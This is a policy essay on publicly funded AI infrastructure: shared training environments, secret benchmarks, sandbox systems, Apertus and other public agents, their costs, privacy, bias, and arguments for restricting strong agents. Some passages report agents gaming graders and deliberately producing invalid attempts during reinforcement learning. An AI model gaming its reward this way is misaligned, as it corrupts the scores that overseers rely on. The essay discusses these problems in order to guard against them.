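At the early-2026 prices described earlier, 10,000 tasks would cost $2–20 million, and the copy would add perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. The government would pay this once, no matter how many developers used the result.

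The secret test must be large enough to separate good agents from slightly better ones. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the margin is 7.8 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2.5 with 1,000.

### Open collections that already exist

Governments can build on existing environments, at least in coding. Prime Intellect launched its Environments Hub in August 2025 because environments were "fragmented, closed, and hard to share", according to its announcement, *Environments Hub* (2025). Anyone can publish an environment there as a software package that others can install. Two months later the company had gathered more than 400 environments and tests, partly by paying cash bounties, according to its *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025).

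The tasks have since multiplied. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes 23 open task sets that developers can use through one interface. They contain about 365,000 tasks: 198,000 in software engineering, 28,600 in operating a computer by typed commands, and 137,600 in searching for information.

These totals overstate the number of usable tasks. Prime Intellect checked several of the sets by confirming that each task's reference solution passed and, in some cases, that doing nothing failed. The table shows how many tasks it kept.

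| Task set | Original tasks | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The headline figure of 365,000 tasks still includes about 28,000 that the company removed from its cleaned versions of the last two sets. The company has not yet checked every set.

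OpenEnv addresses a different problem, the lack of a common way to connect environments to training software. Its standard has three basic commands: in the benefits office, *reset* would restart Ana's case, *step* would carry out one action and return the new page and any reward, and *state* would report how far the case had got. Several widely used training programs support it, though the project warns that it is still experimental and may change. Its technical committee includes Nvidia, Hugging Face, Prime Intellect and Meta's PyTorch team, but also Mercor and Fleet AI. Mercor sells training tasks, so it has some reason to want a common standard but less reason to want good environments to be free.

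Individuals and small companies use these collections. *Exploring Environments Hub* (2025) describes how one hobbyist set out to explore the Hub and ended up training a model. The Decoder reports that Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-3 model on data from contributed environments.

The measured gains are encouraging, although none of them isolates the effect of open tasks. Prime Intellect trained Zhipu's open-weight GLM-4.5-Air on the cleaned Scale-SWE tasks for two days, and its chart shows the success rate on test tasks rising from around 40% to 52%. The run used six servers. If each had eight processors, as is usual, and a processor rents for $4 an hour, the run would have cost about $9,200, which many university departments could afford.

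*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment by the company General Reasoning, which trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents, using 147 environments with 2.2 million tasks. During reinforcement learning, the model's average score on 16 tests outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and its score on one test of financial work rose from 24.1% to 41.5%. However, the company had built most of the environments itself, and Zarov and colleagues do not report what the open ones contributed.

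The run used only 30,509 different tasks, 1.4% of those available, so a developer of this size is unlikely to run out. Quality was a bigger problem. Zarov and colleagues ran into faults in nearly all the open environments, such as incomplete instructions, missing reference solutions and graders that agents could cheat. A public body might do more good by repairing existing tasks and adding neglected fields, such as benefits claims, than by paying for another 100,000 coding tasks.

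### The machinery behind a shared environment

An environment that works on one laptop may fail when dozens of developers use it at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Chinese developer DeepSeek runs sandboxes for training and testing its models. One unit of the system has about 160 servers with 30,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory. It runs about 3 million sandboxes a day and up to 380,000 at once.

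Demand comes in bursts because a training program makes many attempts at once. A single job may need 32,000 sandboxes. When DeepSeek's own machines are more than 80% busy, the system sends some new work to rented cloud servers. A public body could do the same before a popular test deadline, so it would not need to own enough machines for its busiest day.

Most sandboxes spend most of their time nearly idle, waiting for the model to choose its next action. About 90% use no more than 5% of the processing power they requested. DeepSeek can therefore fit up to 3,200 *containers*, light sandboxes that share the core of the server's operating system, on one server. For work that needs stronger separation, it uses *microVMs*, small virtual computers with their own operating systems, and fits up to 800 on a server.

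A public service would run agents from developers who do not know or trust one another, so it should probably use microVMs. If ten teams train at once, each making 64 attempts at each of 100 tasks, they need 64,000 sandboxes. At DeepSeek's highest density, microVMs would require 80 servers, half of one DeepSeek unit, while containers would require 20. These servers run the copied office and do not need AI chips, but the developers need them to run and train their models.

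Starting thousands of sandboxes is slow if each server first has to download all their files. Programs in a typical sandbox read only 4–13% of the stored files, so DeepSeek fetches files when a program needs to read them. In a test with 8,192 containers, this cut the time to finish all the tasks from more than an hour to about 35 minutes.

Reliability affects the quality of training as well as its speed. If the copied website goes down halfway through a claim, the agent fails and the training program penalises behaviour that may have been correct. The service should discard such attempts, but only when its own monitoring has recorded an outage. Otherwise agents may learn to produce invalid attempts on purpose, as Cursor's Composer did.

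DeepSeek also uses agents to build new environments, which is cheaper than having people build them all. The building agents have separate accounts from the agents that train in the environments, and DeepSeek removes leftover files so that reference answers do not end up in the finished environment. A benefits office would need the same separation between its task writers and its users.

A sandbox for the benefits office would be much simpler to build than DeepSeek's, whose report has well over a hundred authors, a team few public bodies could assemble. In one week DeepSeek's containers used 11,266 different base systems and more than 100,000 task-specific workspaces. In the copied office, every claim could start from the same website with a different set of invented records. The government could also hire a company that already runs sandboxes, as long as the government kept ownership of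 the tasks and the right to move them.

### Simulated claimants and real ones

Even a perfect shared copy of the website would not reproduce the people who use it, and this is the most serious limit on what the copy can replace. Ana supplies her payslips when the agent asks, but a real claimant may photograph the wrong page, misunderstand a question about who lives in the flat, or give up.

A second model could play the claimant, with instructions to forget things and answer vaguely. This would be better than a claimant who always cooperates, but the agent may learn to deal with that model's habits instead of people's. Advisers could improve the simulation with examples from real interviews, if the claimants agreed and the office removed their personal details.

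Real trials are still necessary. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on. If the office has carefully checked the copied forms but never compared its simulated claimants with real ones, a score of 98% is evidence that a system can fill in forms, but very little evidence that it can help people.

The office could invite the five best agents each year to help volunteers with real claims, while a human adviser checks everything before submission. A regulatory sandbox would suit such a trial. The trial would show whether the copy ranks agents correctly. If the same agents lead in both settings, developers can rely on the copy for most of their work, even if every agent scores lower with real claimants. Otherwise the office should improve the simulated claimants before it pays for more tasks.

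The trials would produce far less feedback than a commercial service with millions of users, but perhaps enough to correct the largest errors in the copy. The office could also turn each new difficulty into a task that every developer can use.

### Keeping the test secret

Published tasks soon end up in developers' training data, sometimes by accident. This does no harm to the 8,000 training tasks, but it would ruin the secret test.

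The usual remedy is to replace hidden tasks regularly. If the office replaced 250 of its 1,000 hidden tasks every three months, no task would stay in use for more than a year. The new tasks would cost $50,000 to $500,000 each quarter at early-2026 prices. The office could add the retired tasks to the training set, so the same money would pay for both test and training tasks.

New tasks also help detect leaks. Suppose a model last changed before the test began scores 70% on both the older hidden tasks and the new ones, so the two sets are about equally hard. If a recent agent scores 88% on the older tasks but 76% on the new ones, its developer has probably seen some of the older tasks or trained on close copies.

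When the office tests a hosted model through an API, the provider's servers receive every question. The leading providers' business terms rule out training on these requests by default, but the office cannot verify that they comply. Developers of open-weight models can give the office the weights, so that the tasks never leave its machines. The office should assume that hidden tasks become less secret each time it uses them with an outside service. It should also limit how often a developer can submit an agent, because someone who submits hundreds of slightly different versions can learn a lot from the scores alone.

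### Repairing bad graders

Prime Intellect has seen agents game their graders in its own training runs. It now hides the tests and expected answers until the agent has finished, and plans to run graders in a separate sandbox that the agent cannot access.

Graders can also reject good work. Many coding tasks come from changes that programmers made to real software, and the tests may require details such as the exact wording of an error message. An agent that fixes the fault equally well but differs in one of these details will fail. Checking the reference solution cannot reveal this problem, because the original change always passes its own tests. A benefits grader would make the same mistake if it accepted only "spouse" where the claimant had correctly entered "husband".

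A simple formula gives the effect of both errors. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are really correct, *m* the share of correct attempts that the grader wrongly fails, and *c* the share of bad attempts that it wrongly passes. The measured success rate is

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

If *m* is 20% and *c* is 5%, an agent that is correct half the time scores 42.5%, and one that is correct 60% of the time scores 50%. A real improvement of 10 points therefore raises the score by only 7.5. This slows learning, but the better agent still scores higher.

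Errors that an agent can exploit do more damage, because training makes them more common. If the first agent learned to get 30% of its bad attempts accepted instead of 5%, its score would rise from 42.5% to 55% even though its work had not improved. The office should therefore have people read a sample of high-scoring attempts throughout the year, not only when it first publishes the tasks.

When environments are shared, many developers will find faults that a single buyer would miss. Prime Intellect publishes the tasks it has excluded so that others can check its decisions, and Zarov and colleagues plan to release repaired versions of popular open environments. When a developer fixes an exclusive environment, nobody else benefits. Outsiders cannot inspect hidden graders this way, but the office could use one grading program for both hidden and published tasks and keep only the claimants'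 details secret.

### Whether the leaders would gain most

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can also train on a public environment, and they could make far more attempts at each task than a small company could. A free environment intended to help smaller companies catch up might therefore put them further behind.

This seems unlikely in coding, because large developers already have plenty of tasks. DeepSeek used about 156,000 task-specific workspaces in a single week of early 2026, more than the 135,000 ready-made task environments in Prime Intellect's catalogue. Open collections add little for such a company, but they give universities task environments they could not otherwise afford.

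A copy of a benefits office would be new to every company, so the leading companies might well gain as much from it as their rivals, or more. This is welcome for a task with a fixed standard. Ana needs a correct claim, and it does not matter to her whether a large or small company's agent completes it. The concern is stronger for positional tasks, such as negotiating rents. If the government built a shared environment for that, the company with the most computing power might produce the best negotiator and sell it to landlords.

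Excluding the largest companies would be difficult, since they could obtain downloadable tasks through someone else, and it would deprive their many users of better agents. Charging them is more practical. The draft rules for the EU's regulatory sandboxes let small companies in free and allow authorities to recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. A benefits office could do the same for access to its hosted copy and spend the money on new hidden tasks. It could also require every company that trains there to take the secret test, so that the public could see whether the gap was closing.

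Small developers would still need computing power. Training on all 8,000 published tasks would cost about $19 million at the supplier Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task, or $2.2 million at the $280 per task that Mercor spent on adapting an existing open-weight model. Most universities and new companies can't afford either sum, so a government that wants them to compete on more than a small sample of the tasks should offer publicly funded compute along with the environment.

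## Publicly run baseline agents

Shared training environments and public compute help developers build better agents, but they do not give people an agent to use. A *public baseline agent* is one that a public body runs, or guarantees from another provider, so that everyone can use an agent of at least a set quality. Most projects called "public AI" supply only part of this.

### Five forms of public provision

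| Form | What the public body supplies | Example | What users still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly trained model | Weights that anyone can download | Apertus, from Swiss public institutions | Computers to run it, and a harness |
| Public service running existing models | A chat page or an API | The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's API for academics | Tools, and new versions from the models' developers |
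| Public agent with tools | A finished agent that can fill in forms and send messages | A benefits office's own claims agent (hypothetical) | Access to other organisations' websites |
| Vouchers | Money to spend on a private agent | Proposed, on the model of school vouchers | A provider that treats them fairly |
| Public compute for researchers | Processor time | The US National AI Research Resource | Someone to turn the research into a service |

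A tenant who wants to claim housing benefit could not use the weights of the larger Apertus model, a file of about 140 gigabytes, until someone ran the model for her. A public chat page could explain the rules, but she would still have to fill in the form. A public agent could complete the claim and ask her to approve it, and a voucher could buy her a private agent that does the same. Public compute might lead to a better agent in a few years. Only the public agent and the voucher would get the form filled in for her this month, although a government could use the weights, chat page and compute to build its agent.

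### Public defenders and school vouchers

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines personal agents that settle everyday conflicts by bargaining. A delivery company's agent might pay a street's residents for the right to drive a diesel truck along it. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity, accepts that poorer people might be unable to afford an agent at first. Governments or charities could provide them with baseline agents, much as public defenders represent defendants who cannot pay for a lawyer.

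The comparison with public defenders also applies to independence, which Krier does not discuss. The state pays public defenders, but they work for their clients against the state. An agent that helps someone appeal against a refused benefit needs the same independence from the office that refused it. Many public defenders in the United States have far more cases than they can handle properly, and publicly run agents could be overstretched too. They can serve any number of clients only if somebody pays for the compute, and a legislature can cut that budget.

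Krier's other model is Sweden's school voucher system, in which the state pays for each pupil's place at whichever approved school the family chooses. "Agent vouchers" would work the same way, so people could leave a provider whose agent served them badly. Swedish schools that take vouchers may not charge families extra, and a government would have to decide whether to apply the same rule to agent providers. If providers can charge extra, a $100 voucher gives a poor user a $100 agent and takes $100 off the price of a rich user's better one. The difference in quality hardly matters for filling in forms, but the rich user keeps the advantage in bargaining. If providers can't charge extra, rich users will probably ignore the voucher and buy privately.

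Krier would give generous credits for healthcare choices, educational planning and democratic decisions, and none for disputes about parking. But a government that draws up such a list is planning people's lives for them, which Krier wants to avoid, so the essay also suggests a basic allowance of compute that people can use as they like. With a flat allowance, no one would have to check what people ask their agents about, as someone would to enforce a list of approved purposes.

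### Proposals for public AI

Several organisations have made broader proposals. Sieker and colleagues' white paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, treats "public" as a matter of degree and recommends that governments support computing power, data and open models together. The Public AI Network, an international group of researchers and advocates, asks whether the public can use a system and hold its operators to account, and whether the results will remain public goods. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, argues on national security grounds that the US government should build and run some AI of its own, so that it does not depend entirely on a few contractors. This would be a much smaller step than nationalisation, because private companies would keep their models.

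The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic only partly supports the Vanderbilt argument. The department replaced most of Anthropic's work within about half a year, so competition among suppliers gave it much of the protection that a public model would have. The argument is stronger for countries whose possible suppliers are all foreign. Switzerland, one of these countries, has gone further than most toward a public model.

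### How Switzerland built Apertus

Apertus is a fully open model from EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS contributed over 10 million processor-hours on its Alps supercomputer to the model and related projects. The ETH Board, which oversees the two institutes, and the telecommunications company Swisscom also supported the work.

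About a hundred people built the Apertus models (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). They trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. The main run used up to 4,096 Nvidia processors and took around 6 million processor-hours. They estimate that repeating it, with the system now working, would take about 90 days and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

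The team also followed stricter data rules than most developers. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask automated programs not to collect their pages. The team applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to older collections too, removing pages that earlier programs had been free to copy. During training, it left some tokens out of the model's learning target to keep the model from memorising whole passages. The model did not reproduce test passages that appeared up to 128 times in the data word for word, except for well-known works such as Shakespeare's plays, which the data contained in many slightly different versions.

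A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For Apertus this gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues made a more detailed count and found that training Apertus took 6.74 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Companies do not publish this figure for today's best models. Epoch AI's rough estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released two months before Apertus, is 5 × 10²⁶, about 74 times as much. The gap with the newest models is probably larger.

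Compute explains only part of Apertus's weaker results, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with slightly less compute than Apertus used. Kimi K2.5 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, whereas Apertus uses all of them. Moonshot also did far more post-training for agent tasks.

### Test results

The table compares the first version's scores, in percent, with those of two open-weight models of about the same size and OLMo 2, a smaller fully open model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran all the tests themselves.

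| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Short programs, best of ten tries (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
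| Common sense in 31 languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

Apertus did best on multilingual work. It also translated between German and six varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, better than Llama. In mathematics it scored about half as high as Llama, which was already nine months old, and Llama scored higher even on knowledge of Switzerland.

The team attributes much of Apertus's weakness in mathematics and coding to its lack of reinforcement learning, which most of the other models had received. The strict data rules also lowered performance. When the team removed data with unsuitable licences from the post-training of a small test model, its average score fell by about 6%. The whole drop came from one general-knowledge test, which the team scored in two ways. The drop was much steeper under the stricter scoring, so part of the problem may have been the format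 of the answers. This experiment covered only post-training, and leaving books and websites out of pretraining may lower performance more.

### Apertus 1.5 and its users

The Swiss team released version 1.5 in July 2026, after training the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens. It accepts images and audio, and it has a thinking mode in which it reasons before answering. In the technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the larger model scores 70.1% on a test of choosing and calling tools, up from 58.0% and within 1.5 points of the 2024 model Llama 3.3. The thinking mode raised the smaller model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 51.2% to 71.4%.

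The main limitation of Apertus for agents is that its thinking mode does not support tool calls. The model's documentation, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, advises against combining the two. An agent handling a benefits claim has to reason about the rules and open the form in the same task, so a developer building on Apertus has to give up thinking mode or tool calls, or switch between modes. The team has made fixing this one of its first targets for the next version.

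Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, describes its aim as trustworthy and transparent AI that organisations can build on. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", Schlag says in *Apertus 1.5*, the announcement by Rietz-Pankoke, Russo and Anchisi (2026).

The canton of Ticino has installed a translation tool that runs on Apertus, because its staff work in many languages with documents that must stay confidential (EPFL, *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*). Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

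Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times, but that the project's community lead knows of only about 70 outside deployments. Singapore's national AI programme adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages, partly because it could see exactly what was in the training data. Liip, a Zurich software agency, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city and decided it was not ready for clients. Artificialy, a company in Ticino, likes it for translation but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at agent tasks. One of its engineers estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. The best open-weight models trail those American models by months.

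Apertus therefore works well for translation and as a model for researchers to study, but it would make a poor baseline agent today. A government that wants to offer its citizens an agent soon should probably use a stronger open-weight model for most tasks, and a model like Apertus where it needs to support a language with few speakers or know where the training data came from.

### The Public AI Inference Utility and Alpha Chat

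Someone also has to run the model. Rietz-Pankoke and colleagues report that CSCS has started a service that lets Swiss academics use Apertus 1.5 through an API. Everyone else can use the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service that hosts open models from public institutions. Anyone can chat with the small Apertus 1.5 model there without logging in, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

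The Utility is small. For the month of Apertus's launch, it set aside 115,000 processor-hours on 20 clusters, which Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) compares to a month of consumer computing in a city the size of Geneva. This is about 160 processors running continuously for a 720-hour month, or one ordinary eight-processor server per cluster. At $4 per processor-hour, it would cost $460,000.

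Amazon Web Services led the partners that supplied this computing power. The Utility has a public purpose, but no government guarantees it, and its users depend partly on the generosity of a company that sells competing services. It could lose much of its capacity if one or two partners withdrew.

Current AI, a partnership that began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to private AI. Its first product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot based on Apertus. Contributors built the chatbot in seven weeks from open-source parts. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, Alpha Chat shows users which tools it is using and how much energy they have consumed, and it lets users delete all their data with one click. It also avoids presenting itself as a person or encouraging long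 sessions.

Seven weeks is fast, which suggests that the software around a model is not the main obstacle to a public service. It is less clear who is responsible for the service. EPFL says that it does not operate Alpha Chat or manage its users' data, and that Current AI and its partners do. This division is normal for software, but someone who loses money because of a public agent's mistake needs one organisation that must answer the complaint.

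### Money announced and computing delivered

Most of the large sums in public AI are targets or requests. The table separates them from what the programmes have put in place.

| Programme | Announced or requested | In place |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource, United States | $2.6 billion over six years, recommended by a federal task force in 2023 | A pilot since January 2024, using existing agency budgets and companies' donations |
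| AI gigafactories, European Union | €20 billion from public and private sources, announced in February 2025 | 76 expressions of interest by June 2025 |
| CalCompute, California | A public computing cluster, under a 2025 state law | A plan due by January 2027, if the legislature funds the work |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion over five years | $400 million in commitments at its launch, and Alpha Chat |
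| Swiss AI Initiative | Over 10 million processor-hours | About 6 million used for the main Apertus run |

The Swiss programme has the smallest headline figure, but its scientists did get access to processors. EPFL reports that in a later round the initiative allocated 8.5 million processor-hours to large research projects. At $4 an hour, that is worth $34 million.

Contributions from private partners also make the totals hard to compare. A company that donates $10 million of cloud credits at list price may have given up much less than that, and researchers can use the credits only on that company's cloud. Processor-hours delivered to users are a better measure than money if the processor type is stated.

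These programmes mainly serve researchers and companies. Public compute is the right answer for a country whose universities can't train models. It does little for a person who has no agent, unless somebody also pays to run one for them.

### What an agent for ten million people would cost

If a government offers an agent to ten million people and each gives it ten tasks a month, the agent handles 1.2 billion tasks a year. A typical task, such as completing a form, takes 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. The input is large because the model rereads the pages and its own earlier steps.

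Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens. Assume that input costs a fifth as much, the same ratio that Anthropic uses, or $0.88 per million. The price of a task is then

0.2 × $0.88 + 0.01 × $4.40 = $0.22.

With Claude Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same task would cost $2.00.

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $0.22 | $2.00 |
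| Cost per person per year | $26 | $240 |
| Cost for ten million people | $264 million | $2.4 billion |
| Cost if each person gives it 100 tasks a month | $2.6 billion | $24 billion |

The service would also need staff. If one task in 200 requires 15 minutes from a human adviser who costs $40 an hour, that adds $60 million a year and about 900 full-time jobs. If one task in 50 needs an adviser, the cost rises to $240 million, nearly as much as the tokens. A more reliable agent might therefore be worth a higher price per token. 200 engineers and security staff at $200,000 each would add $40 million. With GLM-5.2 and the lower estimate for advisers, the total is $364 million a year, or about $36 per person.

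Computing capacity should not be an obstacle, since the agent would process about 0.7 trillion tokens a day, less than 2% of what the hosting company Fireworks was handling in August 2026. But at $4 an hour, $264 million would rent about 7,500 processors for a full year, 47 times the number in the Utility's allocation for September 2025. Donated capacity would therefore not be enough for a service covering a whole population, which would need a substantial budget.

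The estimate depends most on how much people use the agent. Some people would never use a public agent, while others would run it all day, and a few heavy users could take up most of the budget. Discounts for text the model has already processed could cut the cost considerably, and long tasks could raise it. A government would need some limit, such as a monthly allowance with extra tasks for people dealing with an illness or a court case.

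### Building a model or hosting one

| Option | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Main training run for a model like Apertus | $24 million |
| Training run on the scale of Grok 4 | $1.8 billion |
| Post-training an open-weight model on 10,000 shared tasks | $26–44 million |
| Running an open-weight agent for ten million people | $264 million a year |

The first figure is 6 million processor-hours at $4 each, and excludes salaries, failed runs and earlier experiments. The second assumes that xAI's computers were as efficient as the Swiss ones. A training run of that size would take almost five years on all 10,752 of Alps's processors.

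Hosting an existing open-weight model gives better value for a baseline agent than training a new one. A government could train the model further on tasks from its own benefits offices and courts, and spend the rest of its budget on running it. The further training would cost about as much as building a second Apertus, but would start from a much stronger model.

A country that never trains a model depends on foreign developers to keep publishing theirs. A public model offers some protection if they stop, and $24 million is a modest sum for a rich country. That protection works only if the team can build something useful when it is needed, so the team's experience may be worth more than the model it produces.

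Countries could also share the cost. An article on Public AI's website by Diane Coyle and others calls for "an Airbus for AI", a joint frontier laboratory built from existing national laboratories and leading companies. If ten countries split the cost of a training run the size of Grok 4's, each would pay about $180 million, which is affordable.

Airbus is an encouraging example because European governments created a competitor to Boeing that none could have built alone. However, they began in 1970, and Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. A late entrant can still sell a good airliner because airliners stay in service for decades, but a model can fall behind within months, so a laboratory whose members have to agree on every budget and division of work would struggle to keep up. A joint laboratory therefore needs an independent director and several years of funding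 up front. Without both, the participating countries would do better to pool their spending on data, tests and post-training.

### Feedback, procurement and suppliers

Public models have had little feedback from users. ICTjournal's *L'IA suisse Apertus s'associe à Lumo, l'assistant IA de Proton* (2026) reports that Proton, a Geneva company known for encrypted email, now offers Apertus 1.5 in its assistant, Lumo, and lets users choose to send feedback to the Apertus researchers. Everything else in their conversations stays encrypted. Schlag says open models have lacked this kind of feedback from real use.

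Volunteers will supply much less data than a company collects by default, and people who choose an encrypted assistant are not typical users. A national agent would have less trouble getting enough data. If users chose to rate 1% of the 100 million monthly tasks in the example above, it would collect a million ratings a month. The shortage is due mostly to the small number of users rather than to public ownership.

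Slow purchasing may do more harm. Suppose the best open-weight model is six months behind the frontier and a government takes nine months to choose, test and install it. The public agent is then 15 months behind on its first day, and 39 months behind by the end of a two-year contract that fixes the model. A contract should let the operator change models within weeks, once the new one has passed the same secret test. Privacy may also require quick updates. The Apertus team has no output filter to remove personal data after a complaint. It handles such requests by retraining, and the Swiss AI Initiative strongly advises operators to install new weights every six months.

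Even Apertus depends on private suppliers. Alps runs on Nvidia processors. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used answers from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, and a scoring model derived from Llama, to teach Apertus which answers people prefer. These suppliers cannot withdraw the finished Apertus, but the next version would be harder to build without them.

A public agent can also make the government dependent on one contractor. If that contractor supplies the model, the servers and the connections to every government office, replacing it could take years. The government can reduce this risk by owning the harness, the test tasks and the users' saved records, and by using common protocols such as MCP. Public offices should also admit private agents on the same terms as the public one, so that the public agent doesn't become the only way to reach them.

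### Surveillance and bias

An agent that helps someone with taxes, rent and medical appointments learns more about them than any single government office knows. Officials might want to search the agent's records for benefit fraud or undeclared income, and people who feared this would stop asking it for help. Those with the most complicated lives, such as migrants or people in debt, would probably be the first to stop.

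Courts can order companies to hand over records from private agents. The particular danger of a public agent is that the state could access users' records in bulk without a court order. A law could protect users' conversations in the same way as talks with a lawyer, and an independent body could run the service. Encryption would be safer still, because a later government could repeal the law. If the state instead gave people vouchers for private agents, the records would be spread among several companies and no official would hold them all.

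Bias could be harder to notice. A government's agent might describe government policy too favorably, or fail to mention that a claimant could appeal. The Swiss team tried to make its choice of values open to inspection by writing a charter of 11 principles, including harm prevention and human control, and surveying 163 Swiss residents about it. On average, 97% of those who had an opinion agreed with each principle.

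This is more openness than most developers offer, but it is weak evidence of neutrality. Almost everybody favours accuracy and respect, but people disagree about how a model should apply them to questions about immigration or taxes. The team had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, rather than people, score those answers against the charter, so the scores depend on how a Chinese company's model applies Swiss values. However, the training data and methods are public, so anyone who suspects a slant can look for its cause.

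A secret test could check directly for the most damaging kind of bias. It could include claims that an office has wrongly refused, where the public agent should recommend an appeal. An outside body could publish how often the agent does so.

### Whether cheap private agents are enough

Many economists would say that a public agent is unnecessary. If an adequate agent costs about $26 a year to run, companies can give it away to attract customers, as they already do with search and email. Taxpayers would then be paying for a worse version of something people already get for free. Krier expects the cost of basic agents to approach zero, and thinks that in most cases users will move to whichever agent serves them best. The evidence from Switzerland fits this view, since few people would choose Apertus over a leading company's free chatbot for everyday questions.

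The objection is persuasive for general use. But a provider that offers a free agent still has to recover its costs, perhaps through advertising, training data or a paid plan. The free agent may have tight limits or steer users towards sellers who pay the provider, and the provider can change these terms at any time. The price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly, but the best agents remain expensive, so a free agent may fill in forms well but bargain poorly.

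Some users are also of little commercial interest. No company will earn much from 60,000 Romansh speakers, and Ticino's migration office cannot send confidential files to a free chatbot. Companies also have little reason to learn the unusual cases in one country's housing benefit, which the benefits office has to handle every day.

These reasons support a public agent for dealing with public offices, for confidential work and for neglected languages, but not a public replacement for every private agent. For other tasks, vouchers could help people whom the free plans exclude, at a lower cost than running a separate service for everyone.

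A government can test the objection before it spends much, by giving the leading free agents the same secret test of benefits claims that it would set for its own agent. The test should cover every official language and stay within the limits of the free plans. If the free agents pass, and their terms protect claimants' data, the money would do more good spent on advisers for people who cannot or will not use an agent. If they fail, the results will show which tasks and languages a public agent should cover first.

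## The case for restricting access to the strongest agents

Open interfaces, shared training environments and public agents would all let more people use capable agents. A few of those people will want to shut down a hospital or make a biological weapon. The main argument for restricting access to the strongest agents runs as follows:

1. Some AI capabilities would let a few people do very great harm.
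2. Wide access puts these capabilities into more hands, including those of people who would misuse them.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.
4. A few developers are easier to oversee than many.
5. The strongest agents should therefore stay restricted.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts much of this. In a July 2026 Anthropic post on open-weight models, he worries that "sufficiently capable models may be able to quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses" from easily obtained ingredients, whereas defences take years to prepare. He adds that it is hard to put safeguards on open-weight models or monitor their use, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Yet he opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable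 model, open or closed, before release, so presumably only a model that failed would stay restricted.

### Evidence of dangerous capabilities

The best evidence comes from computer security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said the company did not plan to make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another went undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux into an attack that gives an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

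The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. But Mythos may be further ahead at attacking software than at finding flaws. It was the first model to complete both of the British AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, and Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws.

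Models that anyone can download are also becoming dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could turn security fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

The number of users matters because very dangerous people are rare. Suppose one person in ten million would attempt a mass killing if an agent made it easy. A group of 10,000 users would probably include no such person, but a billion users would include 100 on average. Safeguards and incompetence would each stop some of them, but a single success could be a catastrophe.

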